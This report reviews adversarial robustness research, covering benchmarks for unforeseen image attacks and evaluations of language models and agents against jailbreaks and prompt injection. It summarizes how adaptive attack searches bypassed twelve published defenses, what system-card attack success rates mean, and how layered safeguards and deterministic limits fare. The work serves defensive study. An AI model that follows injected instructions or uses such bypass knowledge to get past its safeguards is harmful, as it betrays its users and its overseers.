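Searching for harmful settings matters as much here as it does for small pixel changes. The ordinary ResNet-50 had a higher average accuracy than the ℓ∞-trained one under random settings (55.2% versus 40.6%), but a lower one under optimized settings (1.6% versus 10.0%). A developer who tried only random snow and warping would have picked the model that does worse against the optimized attacks.

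### MultiRobustBench

Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, tested 16 CIFAR-10 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each, 180 attacks in all. The attacks include three norms, recoloring, two kinds of warping and changes to JPEG data. None of the models had trained on all of them. The score for each attack is

100 × (the model's accuracy) / (the accuracy of a small network trained against that attack)

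The highest average score was 67.76, while the highest worst-case score was 3.30. The three models with the highest worst-case scores ranked fourth to sixth by average score.

The paper correctly says that every model does worse than random guessing in the worst case, although 3.30 is a ratio and not an accuracy. The small network's accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the model's accuracy under its worst attack is at most 3.3%, while random guessing among ten classes is right 10% of the time.

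The comparison with random guessing makes the models look worse than they are, because a successful attack steers a model towards wrong answers and so normally pushes accuracy below the 10% expected from guessing. The strongest attacks were also about three times the training budget for ℓ∞ and five times for ℓ2, so some of the failures may come from the size of the changes rather than their unfamiliarity. But the models were weak against warping. Averaged over all strengths, the best score against one of the two warping attacks was only 38.48.

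Extra data and larger networks also helped less than they do against a single attack. In tests with one training method, adding a million generated images raised the average score but left the worst-case score about the same. Longer training raised the average score but lowered the worst-case score, and the two smaller networks usually did better than the two larger ones.

### Training on several norms

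The simplest remedy is to train against more attacks. For each image, the developer can generate an ℓ1, an ℓ2 and an ℓ∞ attack, then train on the average of the three losses or only on the highest. This takes nearly three times as much computing as ordinary adversarial training. Picking one of the attacks at random each time takes less. Meta Noise Generation (MNG) does this and also trains a second network to generate noise that improves robustness.

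Kaufmann and colleagues tested MNG on a CIFAR-10 version of their benchmark. The text of the paper says that it raised average accuracy from 21.4% to 51.1%, but the best model without it in the same comparison had 39.8%, so the gain is 11.3 points. Their other results put even that in doubt:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Average over eight attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.8% | 7.4% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 86.5% | 39.8% |
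| ℓ∞, 8/255, with PixMix | 87.1% | 47.4% |
| Three norms (MNG) | 88.9% | 51.1% |
| ℓ2, 0.5, with generated pictures | 95.2% | 51.2% |
| ℓ∞, 4/255, with generated pictures | 92.4% | 51.5% |

PixMix blends the training pictures with abstract patterns. The last two models trained on 50 million generated pictures and only one norm, yet they did as well as MNG and were more accurate on unaltered pictures. MNG's accuracy on unaltered pictures also matches that of a version on MultiRobustBench that used extra training data, so some of MNG's gain probably came from data too. Similarly, on MultiRobustBench, a model trained on three norms with extra data scored 67.76 on average, and one trained on ℓ2 alone with a million generated pictures scored 65.44.

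Training on three norms makes sense when the attacker may use any of them. It seems to offer little protection against warping or snow beyond what more data provides.

### Training on a perceptual distance

Another approach is to replace the norm with a measure closer to human vision. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, use LPIPS, which feeds two pictures into a trained network and compares the values they produce inside it. If φ(x) is the list of those values, the distance is

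d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖

Perceptual adversarial training trains a model on attacks that stay within a limit on how different the altered image looks from the original, as estimated by a neural network. This single limit is meant to cover every change that people barely notice, including small shifts and recoloring.

The training generalizes somewhat. On 100 ImageNet classes, Kaufmann and colleagues found that a network trained this way had an average accuracy of 26.2% over the eight attacks, compared with 25.0% for the best ℓ2-trained network. On MultiRobustBench, models trained this way had the two highest worst-case scores, but those scores were only 3.30 and 3.04, and both models had clean accuracies of only about 72%.

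Even a perfect measure of which changes people notice would not cover most of the attackers that Gilmer and colleagues describe, because attackers such as pirates and spammers don't care whether anyone notices their changes.

### Penalizing large changes in the scores

Ordinary adversarial training only asks for the right answer on the attacked picture. Suppose one altered picture of a dog gives "dog" a lead of 5 points and another gives it a lead of 0.1. Both are correct, but an unfamiliar attack that goes slightly further could flip the second. Variation regularization, which Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) proposed in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, adds a penalty for such differences to the training loss:

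λ · max over x′, x″ within the budget of ‖h(x′) − h(x″)‖

Here h(x) is the list of scores that the network gives to picture x, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Adding the penalty to perceptual training raised average accuracy under attack in the 100-class ImageNet test from 26.2% to 29.5%, the best result there among the methods designed for unforeseen attacks. However, accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 75.0% to 69.4%, a larger change than the gain under attack.

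### Updating a model after release

Developers can also update a model when a new attack appears. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) studies this approach. The developer trains the model against the attacks known at release, then fine-tunes it (continues training it briefly) whenever someone discovers another. In the paper's experiments, the first training took 100 passes through the data and each update took 10.

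A model loses robustness to old attacks as it learns to resist a new one. Including the old attacks in each update helps but takes more computing. Dai and colleagues also penalize the largest distance between the model's scores for an altered picture and its scores for the original. This is closely related to variation regularization, because if the scores for every altered version are within d of the original's, the scores for any two altered versions are within 2d of each other.

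Their reason for the penalty is a bound on how differently two attacks can affect a model. Let d₁ and d₂ be the average distances that attacks 1 and 2 can move the scores at most, and let M limit how fast the loss changes with the scores. Then, apart from a sampling error,

loss under attack 1 − loss under attack 2 ≤ M · (d₁ + d₂)

If M is 1, d₁ is 0.3 and d₂ is 0.2, the two losses differ by at most 0.5. The bound is useful once the developer knows both attacks. It guarantees little about an unforeseen attack, because training against attack 2 reduces d₂ directly but may leave d₁ large.

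In a sequence of ℓ2, warping and recoloring attacks, the penalty raised union accuracy by 5.48 points. Random noise could replace the penalty during initial training and took less computation, but it wasn't enough during updates.

Updating only helps against attacks that the developer knows about. Dai and colleagues allow the model to be less robust for a grace period after the defender learns of each attack. An attacker who keeps a method secret can continue to use it. Fine-tuning also requires a program that can generate the attack, and a few altered pictures from an incident don't provide one.

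Recent work hasn't removed these limits. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reviews training on several attacks, new loss functions, larger networks and combinations of networks, and describes their gains as limited.

### Are published attacks still unforeseen?

Once a benchmark for unforeseen attacks is public, any developer can prepare for the attacks in it. Kang and colleagues asked developers not to train on their test attacks, but such a rule is hard to enforce. The 2025 experiments on updating models used all eight main attacks from ImageNet-UA for training. That was reasonable for a study of adaptation, but those attacks can no longer measure how robust the resulting models are to unforeseen attacks.

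Developers can also fit a benchmark without training on it. A developer who builds twenty models and publishes the one with the best score has used the test attacks to choose it. Kaufmann and colleagues offer the eleven attacks outside their test set for choosing between models, which helps if developers use only those.

Like ordinary test sets, these benchmarks can be useful even though they are public, as long as the results don't depend too much on which attacks they include. If a model trained only on ℓ2 changes gets better at resisting snow and warping, its robustness has generalized, even if its developers knew about those attacks.

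Kaufmann and colleagues recommend ℓ2 training over ℓ∞ training because it gave ResNet-50 a higher average on ImageNet-UA, 13.9% against 10.0%. That lead comes entirely from the JPEG attack, where ℓ2 training scored 39.7% and ℓ∞ training scored 6.9%. Over the other seven attacks, ℓ2 training averaged 10.2% and ℓ∞ training averaged 10.4%, so ℓ∞ training would have been slightly ahead without JPEG. Kang and colleagues also found ℓ2 training better, but their six test attacks included a JPEG attack as well.

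The advantage of adversarial training over ordinary training is much more consistent across attacks. Both robust ResNets beat the ordinary one on all eight attacks, although the gain against kaleidoscope was less than one point. A gain on every kind of attack is fair evidence that a method generalizes. A lead of a few points in the average is weaker evidence because it may come from a single attack.

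Results on ImageNet-UA don't show how a model will do against the next attack, because the benchmark's attacks had to be fast, adjustable in strength and suitable for gradient search, and real attackers don't choose their methods that way. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), which tests models under three norms and common kinds of image damage, similarly notes that earlier research on models trained from scratch found only a weak link between robustness to artificial damage and robustness to natural changes in the data.

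*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) trained detectors against either PGD or MalGuise, an attack that rewrites a malicious program without breaking it. Training against MalGuise gave no robustness to PGD, and training against PGD didn't consistently help against MalGuise, even with a larger budget.

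## Evaluating language models and agents

Attacks on language models come in two main kinds. In a jailbreak, the user gets the model to produce something its developer has forbidden, such as instructions for making a weapon. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in text the model reads, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them against its user's intent. Prompt injection is most dangerous for agents, which can send messages, change files or spend money.

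Evaluating the robustness of a language model still means finding out what happens on the worst input, which is much harder for text than for images. Rando and colleagues argue that robustness problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate.

### What changes when the output is text

An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the label is wrong, which a program can check. Harmful output from a language model has no definition that a program can check in the same way, and even people struggle to judge it. Someone without expertise can't easily tell whether bomb-making instructions would work, for example. Prompt injection is easier to score, because an agent either sent a forbidden email or didn't. But the test needs a simulated office with working email, files and calendars, and adding new tasks takes a lot of work.

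The input to a language model also has no natural limit. A perturbation budget makes sense for images because a large enough change, such as turning a cat into a dog, changes the right answer. But a language model should refuse to explain how to build a weapon whatever the user types, so researchers almost always allow any text. Without a budget, they can't plot accuracy against ε, and a certificate has no bounded set of inputs to cover. Some successful attacks also reveal nothing new, such as getting a model to repeat a harmful passage the user has just typed.

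Many studies of language models also let an attacker who has the model's parameters retrain it. The attacker wants information from the model and doesn't care if retraining makes it worse at everything else. Retraining would be pointless as an attack on an image classifier, because anyone can train a classifier to be wrong.

Searching for attacks is also harder for language models than for image classifiers, because text can't be changed gradually. PGD can move a pixel value from 100 to 102 and check whether that helped, but there is nothing halfway between two tokens (words or pieces of words), and the gradient is a poor guide to what happens when one replaces the other. This makes the search harder even though there are fewer possibilities. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens, far fewer than the allowed versions of one CIFAR-10 picture. According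 to Nasr and colleagues, a well-known gradient attack takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 queries each) to optimize 20 tokens, while AutoAttack used at most 6,691 per image in the comparison by Scionis and colleagues. For years, skilled people have found better attacks on language models than programs have, whereas programs have done better on images.

Many leading models run only on their developers' servers, and developers update them without notice. An evaluator who repeats a test a month later may be testing a different model, or the same model behind a new filter. Even a model that hasn't changed may answer the same prompt differently. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) ran two open models with settings that should always give the same answer to the same prompt. In one check of 700 prompts, 6.3% of the answers differed from the first run, because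 tiny rounding differences had changed which of two almost equally likely words the model chose.

Rando and colleagues raise several objections to their own position, including that researchers are finally working on the right problem. Small pixel changes were always a stand-in for real attacks, and researchers don't have to invent a similar stand-in for text. This is a good defense of the choice of problem, and the earlier evidence on unforeseen attacks supports it, but it doesn't make the results easier to measure. Rando and colleagues accept that showing a real vulnerability is useful even when "harm" is vague, but they want research aimed at scientific understanding to use narrow, formal problems.

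A rule that a language model must never explain how to make explosives is hard to define and harder to test, because a user can split a forbidden question into several innocent ones. This complicates the argument that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial images. The argument is that a model could withhold the forbidden information entirely, while an image classifier has to keep recognizing cats as it resists attacks.

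### When the judge is a model

Tens of thousands of answers are too many to read by hand, so evaluators usually use another language model as a judge of which ones are harmful. Rando and colleagues list several problems with this. Many judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is useless. Adversarial text can also fool judges. And if a defense filters answers with a model similar to the judge, both will miss the same harmful answers, and the defense will get a nearly perfect score.

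Alotaibi and Ahmed sent a judge model the same question twice, with its randomness turned off, and repeated this test 6,474 times. The verdict changed in 4.7% of the tests. The judge also refused to give a verdict on 240 of 8,003 answers, mostly answers to successful attacks. A second judge classified 167 of the 240 as harmful. Counting the refusals as failed attacks would have lowered the measured attack success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for most of the defenses.

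One of the researchers also labelled 618 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts:

| | Judge: harmful | Judge: not harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Person: harmful | 342 | 152 |
| Person: not harmful | 60 | 64 |

By this person's standard, the judge missed almost a third of the successful attacks. The sample overstates the problem, because it consists mostly of answers on which the judge had given conflicting verdicts or refused to give one, and the standard is one person's opinion. But errors of this size can easily reverse a comparison between defenses a few percentage points apart, though not a difference as large as 74% against 3%. Nasr and colleagues checked every successful attack by hand to deal with this problem.

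### Twelve defenses and four kinds of search

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defenses in October 2025. Most had originally reported attack success rates near zero, usually against a fixed list of old attacks or a general-purpose search with little computing power. The new tests used four kinds of search, all of which propose an attack, score the result and try again:

- Gradient methods adapted from image attacks.
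- Reinforcement learning, which trains a language model to write better attacks.
- Evolutionary search, in which a language model rewrites the most promising attacks so far.
- People, in an online competition with more than 500 participants.

For each defense, Nasr and colleagues chose the method they thought most likely to work. These are the highest success rates they report for the automated searches:

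| Approach | Defense | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the model's instructions | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% for both |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training the model on attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% for both |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Adding a separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% for all three |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Running a check that the attacker doesn't know about | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |
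| | MELON | 95% |

Fixed attacks from a public benchmark had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the first two defenses and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. Knowledge of the defense raised the search's success rate against MELON from 76% to 95%.

On a selected subset of the tests, human participants succeeded in every case and evolutionary search in 69%, so the search missed attacks that existed. This doesn't show that a typical person beats the program, because the comparison is between one program and the combined efforts of hundreds of people.

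As in the earlier studies of image defenses, the 12 defenses aren't a random sample, and Nasr and colleagues tested each one separately. They deliberately gave the attacker plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defense could be broken, not how much computing power that would take. A detector that fails against a determined attacker may still stop careless ones, and they recommend detectors for that limited purpose.

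They compare the failure of the trained defenses to an old result from image research, where training on a fixed set of attacks protects a model against little else. A larger set doesn't necessarily help. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Stockholm. They ran two automated attack tools against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, then retrained the model on the attacks that had worked:

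| Attack tool | Practice tasks broken, of 560 | Working attacks found | Test tasks broken after retraining, of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PISmith | 68.75% | 7,132 | 19 |
| RL-Hammer | 33.39% | 4,282 | 11 |

The last column shows results for the most successful of three new attacks. The tool that found more attacks produced the weaker defense, and the same happened in three of the four setups. A difference of eight tasks could partly be chance, but the researchers' explanation is plausible. They say both tools kept rewording a few ideas, so many of the attacks differed only in wording.

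The researchers' own system, PIPETTE, rewards the attack tool for finding new kinds of attack. Off-the-shelf attacks got past the resulting agents less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who could revise their attacks about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 test tasks, which the researchers had picked because they were known weak spots.

Developers also need to check that a defended agent can still complete ordinary tasks, since an agent could resist every attack by refusing every request. The retrained Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than the original model's 61.86%. In one test, PromptGuard blocked slightly more attacks than PIPETTE, but the agent it protected completed only 16.19% of its users' tasks, because PromptGuard discards any document it flags, including those the agent may need.

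### One attempt and many

An attack success rate means little without the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If attempts are independent, a 1% chance of success per attempt becomes a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. Measured rates usually rise more slowly. The first three rows below come from the system card for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic published with the model in July 2026. The last row comes from an earlier benchmark reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The last column applies this calculation to the rate for one attempt.

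| Model | One attempt | Several attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| | | 63% within 100 | 99% |

The rates for Opus 5 are too small and too heavily rounded to be very informative. The gap for GPT-5.6 Sol is clear and probably arises because successes cluster in certain scenarios. Suppose 22% of scenarios are vulnerable, with a 14% chance of success per attempt, and the rest are completely safe. The average success rate for one attempt is then 3.1%. Over 15 attempts, at least one succeeds in about 90% of the vulnerable scenarios and none succeed in the others, which gives an overall rate of 19.7%, very close to the measured figure.

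When successful attacks cluster in certain scenarios, further attempts add less and less. The average success rate also understates the danger in those scenarios, and an attacker may be able to choose the scenario.

Anthropic's other tests make this easier to see, because they report both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios with at least one success. The attackers in these tests could refine their attacks. These are the results without added safeguards and with extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it acts:

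| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8: attempts | Opus 4.8: scenarios | Opus 5: attempts | Opus 5: scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 |
| Web browsing | 10 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 |

For Opus 5, almost the same share of attempts succeeded in coding as in computer use, but the attacker broke a third of the coding scenarios and only one of the 14 computer-use scenarios. About 15 of the 2,800 computer-use attempts succeeded, all in that one scenario, so the success rate there was about 7.5%. An attacker who targeted it would have an even chance of succeeding within nine attempts. In the 11 vulnerable browsing scenarios, about 43% of attempts succeeded.

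Scenario rates correspond more closely to robust accuracy, which for Opus 5 in coding is therefore at most 67.5%.

The number of attempts needed to find an attack matters less once one works. Anthropic points out that a single text on a public web page can compromise every agent that reads it, so an attacker can test attacks in private and publish only the version that succeeded.

### Progress in the worst case, or against known attackers?

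The 15-attempt figures for Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol come from the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark. The security company Gray Swan built it with Anthropic, other developers and government institutes in Britain and the United States. The benchmark has 28 scenarios and uses 1,130 attacks that people found in a competition against earlier models. Its designers kept attacks that worked on several models. Opus 5 had the lowest attack success rate of any model tested. Muse Spark, the best model from a company other than Anthropic, had a rate of 16.5%.

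Anthropic ran this comparison itself, but the method doesn't obviously favour its own models. It tested Claude without added safeguards and the others through their public services, which may include safeguards. The more important limitation is the fixed list of attacks. A low score means Opus 5 resists attacks people wrote for other models, and the designers of the 12 defenses were misled by the same kind of evidence.

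Anthropic acknowledges this problem, citing Nasr and colleagues, and responds with tests that use adaptive attackers. These tests are better evidence, with the important exception of the coding test, where the automated attacker practised on earlier models before Anthropic used it on the new ones. Part of the drop from 7.03% to 0.56% may therefore have occurred only because old attacks no longer transfer. A public competition with rewards for successful attacks on Opus 5 itself wasn't ready when the card came out. On the other hand, the attackers had advantages that real ones often lack, such as access to the exact test scenarios and up to 200 attempts at each with no risk of detection.

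The robustness of Anthropic's other models varied widely between settings, which also suggests that the gains are specific to the setting rather than general. Claude Mythos 5 was slightly more robust than Opus 5 in coding, at 0.45%, but failed in 29.7% of browsing attempts. Claude Sonnet 5 was the best of the four in browsing, at 0.93%, but about four times worse than Opus 5 in computer use.

With "auto mode", Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of the card's 129 browsing scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* based its headline on this result. If the scenarios were a random sample, up to about 2.3% of similar ones could still be vulnerable to the same attackers. The attackers also had only ten attempts per scenario, which allowed much less persistence than the coding test.

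Willison (2026), a programmer who has written about prompt injection since 2022, makes a similar point about an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 that had withstood 6,000 attempts. He agrees that developers have made these attacks much harder, but says that 6,000 failed attempts don't guarantee that the next attacker will fail. They would put the success rate below about 0.05% with 95% confidence only if attempts were random, and attackers' attempts are not.

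Rando and colleagues also consider the objection that newer models are harder to attack. They accept that this is generally true, but say that the progress concerns the average case and that most models still produce harmful answers under attack. In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) similarly considers a general solution impossible, but says that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases. A reader replied that the research behind the claim of impossibility concerns jailbreaks, and that a future design might keep trusted and untrusted text apart.

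Against an attacker with 200 attempts, the number of broken scenarios fell from 23 to 13 in coding and from 7 to 1 in computer use. This is more than an improvement in the average, and it seems to be progress against the strongest attackers that Anthropic tested. It is unknown how much of the improvement would hold against a new attacker who worked on Opus 5 for months.

Comparisons over time are also difficult because developers publish different information. VentureBeat found that the system cards for the older models GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 included no attack rates by setting or number of attempts. Anthropic replaced its main outside benchmark in 2026 because its models were close to the maximum score. Anthropic also releases new models quickly. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 came out on September 1, less than six weeks after the one for Opus 5.

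### Layers of safeguards

Since no single defense is reliable, developers combine several. Suppose two filters each miss 10% of attacks. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss only 1%. In general, the share that gets past both is

p₁p₂ + ρ √( p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) )

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares that each filter misses and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. With ρ = 0.5, the two filters together miss 5.5%, which is still better than 10% but far from 1%.

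Two safeguards can inspect different things and still make correlated mistakes. Anthropic says that the two layers of auto mode fail independently because one inspects incoming text and the other inspects outgoing actions, but a cleverly disguised request might get past both. Only measurements can show whether the layers fail independently, and Alotaibi and Ahmed write that nobody had made such measurements for any pair of safeguards.

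Alotaibi and Ahmed used 100 harmful requests to attack seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B, two small open models from 2023. On Vicuna, requests that got past one safeguard tended to get past others, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.65 when the strongest safeguard was excluded. But when they ran the same attack twice on the model without safeguards, the two sets of successes also had a correlation of 0.62. Some requests are easier to get answered than others, and this accounted for about 71% of the overlap. The failures do coincide, but the experiment doesn't show that the safeguards' mechanisms fail together.

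These correlations also can't be used directly in the formula, because it applies only when both filters receive the same prompt, and the attacker wrote a different prompt for each safeguard. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore attacked the complete stack too. Wherever the test was precise enough to detect a difference, more attacks got through than the separate measurements had predicted. The stack also refused 83% of harmless test prompts, compared with the predicted 60%.

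Without safeguards, the main attack succeeded 74% of the time. Five of the seven safeguards made no clear difference when used alone, and a sixth lowered the rate to 65%. The seventh, a separate language model trained to recognize harmful requests and answers, lowered it to 3%. A second kind of attack got past that model 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search effort. One simple filter blocked every prompt from one kind of attack and none from another.

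Results on old 7-billion-parameter models are weak evidence of how strong the safeguards around a current model are, but the uneven contributions of individual layers may be more typical. In Anthropic's coding test, adding a detector for injected instructions cut the share of successful attack attempts on Opus 5 from 0.56% to 0.18%. On Mythos 5, the share fell only from 0.45% to 0.41%, and the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11, presumably by chance. A developer can't assume that a layer will help one model as much as it helped another.

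Rando and colleagues also consider the objection that such layers may be enough, even without a guarantee. They agree that the layers protect users, but worry that complicated and partly secret systems are hard for outsiders to test. Both points seem right. A company with millions of users has good reason to add a filter that stops most attacks, but the filter also makes it harder for outsiders to find the attacks it misses.

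### Limiting what a misled agent can do

Developers can also restrict what an agent can do, on the assumption that an attacker will sometimes mislead the model. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes a system that combines both approaches. Several of its layers are models that check for suspicious text or evaluate proposed actions. Other layers don't depend on a model's judgment, such as the isolated virtual machines where the agent runs code and the fixed rules that limit which web addresses it can open or send information to. Google says it uses these rules because no detector catches every injection.

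Suppose an agent can read its user's email but can contact only two websites. An injected instruction might cause the model to try to send the emails to an attacker's server, but the program that handles the request checks the address against the list of allowed sites and blocks the request. The program never reads the injected text, so the rule holds however the instruction is worded. This provides a worst-case guarantee without requiring a search for the worst-case instruction.

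Like a certificate, the guarantee covers only what is in its specification. If one of the two websites has a public comment page, the agent could post the emails there. A misled agent could also give its user a false summary without contacting anyone.

Information flow control is a more flexible version of the idea. The system labels each piece of data by its source, and anything derived from that data inherits the label. A rule can then forbid the agent from, for example, sending money to an account number it found in an email from a stranger. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft has developed such a system, FIDES, to block prompt injection deterministically, using fixed rules rather than a model's estimate.

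Many ordinary tasks require an agent to act on what it reads. A user who asks an agent to pay a plumber's invoice wants it to use the account number in the email. A rule strict enough to stop a forged invoice would also block this payment. For such cases, Google's system asks the user to confirm high-impact actions and hands the browser over to the user for some sensitive ones. This depends on the user noticing that something is wrong, and on a model that helps decide which actions need confirmation.

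These designs call for a different kind of evaluation, in which the evaluator assumes that an attacker fully controls the model and works out what the model could still read, change or send. The evaluator can determine this definitively, at least for a system small enough to describe completely. If the model could do something irreversible, such as delete the only copy of a file, the system's safety depends on the model again. Willison advises against putting such an agent into production.

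## What organizations do about attacks, and what attackers do

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, published by eight Microsoft researchers in 2020, was the first study to ask companies which attacks on machine learning they feared and what they did about them. It describes a time before most companies used language models, but researchers still compare later surveys with it.

### The 2020 Microsoft interviews

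The researchers spoke to 28 organizations, 18 of them with more than 1,000 employees. At each one they sought out the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, who were sometimes the same person. Sixteen organizations built their models with standard toolkits such as TensorFlow or PyTorch, ten bought machine learning as a cloud service, and two built their systems from scratch.

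All 28 said that the security of their AI systems mattered to the business, but few had done much about it:

- Five had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning.
- Six were ready to assign staff to the problem, all of them large organizations or government bodies.
- Three said that they secured their machine learning systems and 22 said that they didn't. The other three, all government organizations, gave no satisfactory answer.

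One security analyst named targeted phishing and ordinary malware as the main threats and said attacks on models looked "futuristic". Many analysts assumed the popular toolkits already resisted such attacks because large companies had released them.

The paper gives two different figures for its main result. Its introduction says that 25 of the 28 organizations lacked the right tools, while its findings section says 22 of 25. The first figure is correct only if the three organizations that didn't answer also lacked them. If those three had the right tools, the share would be 22 of 28, so it lies somewhere between 79% and 89%. The paper is also inconsistent about what the 22 organizations said. According to the text, they lacked the right tools, but according to a table, they didn't secure their systems at all. These claims differ because a company could take some precautions even with poor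 tools.

The researchers then read out a list of attacks and asked which one would affect the organization most:

| Attack | Organizations |
|---|---|
| Poisoning (tampering with the training data) | 10 |
| Model stealing (copying a model by querying it) | 6 |
| Model inversion (recovering private training data from a model) | 4 |
| Backdoors (hiding a trigger in a model that produces a chosen output) | 4 |
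| Membership inference (finding out whether a record was in the training data) | 3 |
| Adversarial examples | 2 |

These counts add up to 29, which is more than the number of organizations. Each organization could pick only one attack, so at least one count is wrong. The paper suggests that poisoning ranked first because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post abuse in 2016. No organization picked physical-world adversarial examples, perhaps because none worked with things like cars or drones.

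The low score for adversarial examples is limited evidence of how organizations saw the threat. The question was about which attack would hurt most, so an organization could have thought adversarial examples likely but harmless. Only five organizations knew the subject well, so most were choosing from a list of unfamiliar attacks.

The Microsoft study acknowledges that its sample left out start-ups, that most of the organizations were based in the United States or Europe, and that 22 of the 28 worked in security-sensitive fields such as finance and health care. If anything, I expect the bias toward security-sensitive fields to make organizations in general look better prepared than they were. The study also lists tools that were missing, including a shared catalogue of attacks and guidance on repairing a compromised model.

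### Later interviews and surveys

Start-ups don't seem to have been better prepared. Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, interviewed 15 people at European companies with fewer than 200 employees and asked them to draw their systems and mark where an attacker might strike. (The paper dates the interviews to 2019 but says that COVID-19 forced them online, so the year must be a mistake.)

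Many participants confused attacks on models with ordinary security problems. One started to explain how someone might fool a model and ended up talking about access keys. Of the 15 participants, 13 mentioned a defense, and all 13 named an ordinary one such as passwords or encryption. Eight also did something that makes attacks on a model harder, such as having people check its output, but often for other reasons. Seven doubted that attackers had the motive or the ability, and four said the problem was someone else's responsibility.

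For *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (2023), Mink, Kaur and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers, recruited on the freelancing site Upwork, to find out why companies don't deploy defenses. Almost none had tested a model against attacks before release, or thought of doing so, and none monitored a running model for them. Their employers rarely asked them to learn about attacks, and the reading material available to them was mostly research papers. They couldn't judge how much risk their systems faced. It was unclear who was responsible for defending models, and the machine learning and security teams rarely talked to each other.

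This suggests that better tools alone wouldn't have changed much, because people don't look for tools for work they haven't been assigned. But many of these participants built models that forecast sales or property values. An outsider has few ways to feed such a model a harmful input and little to gain from it, so some participants may have been right not to worry about attacks.

*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) is the newest and weakest of these studies. Kakkad and colleagues surveyed 12 professionals, some of whom they had recruited at a conference in 2023. Five had come across security vulnerabilities in their machine learning projects, though this doesn't mean they had been attacked. Even if the 12 were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 72%. People with a background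 in security were more worried about attacks, while a background in machine learning made no clear difference. Kakkad and colleagues call the results exploratory, and we can't use them to judge whether companies have improved since 2020.

### Attacks that practitioners have met

The largest of the surveys also asked about actual attacks. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, sent an anonymous questionnaire to practitioners and got 139 usable replies. Of these, 24 people (17.3%) said that someone had circumvented their AI systems, eight of them more than four times. But most of their descriptions weren't of attacks on a model:

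| What they described | People |
|---|---|
| An attack on a machine learning model | 5 |
| A data breach | 6 |
| Another security problem, such as stolen computing power | 4 |
| Nothing specific enough to classify | 9 |

Three of the five attacks involved inputs to a running model. In one, users spammed a recruitment system to improve their job search. The other two were image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the people who reported them doubted they were deliberate. The remaining two were on training data. In one, workers who labelled data for a partner company felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work.

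Five people out of 139 is 3.6%. The share falls to 2.2% without the two doubtful vehicle cases and rises to 10.1% if all nine unclear replies described attacks on models.

In answer to a different question, one participant said they had seen users test comments to learn what triggered the company's spam and abuse filters, then share what they learned so that others could get past them. Users can search this way for inputs that a model gets wrong without any mathematics.

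The sample could bias these figures in either direction. Grosse and colleagues recruited many participants from online communities, including one for users of a robustness-testing toolkit, and these participants probably care more about attacks than most developers do. Up to 35 participants were academics without industry experience, who would have had less chance to encounter an attack.

A more serious problem is that people can only report attacks they noticed. The 3.6% figure would be right for this group if everyone whose model was attacked had noticed, but if only one in ten had, the right figure would be 36%. There is no way to tell from the survey how many noticed, and the practitioners whom Mink and colleagues interviewed weren't monitoring for attacks. But people may also mistake an ordinary failure for an attack, as the vehicle cases show.

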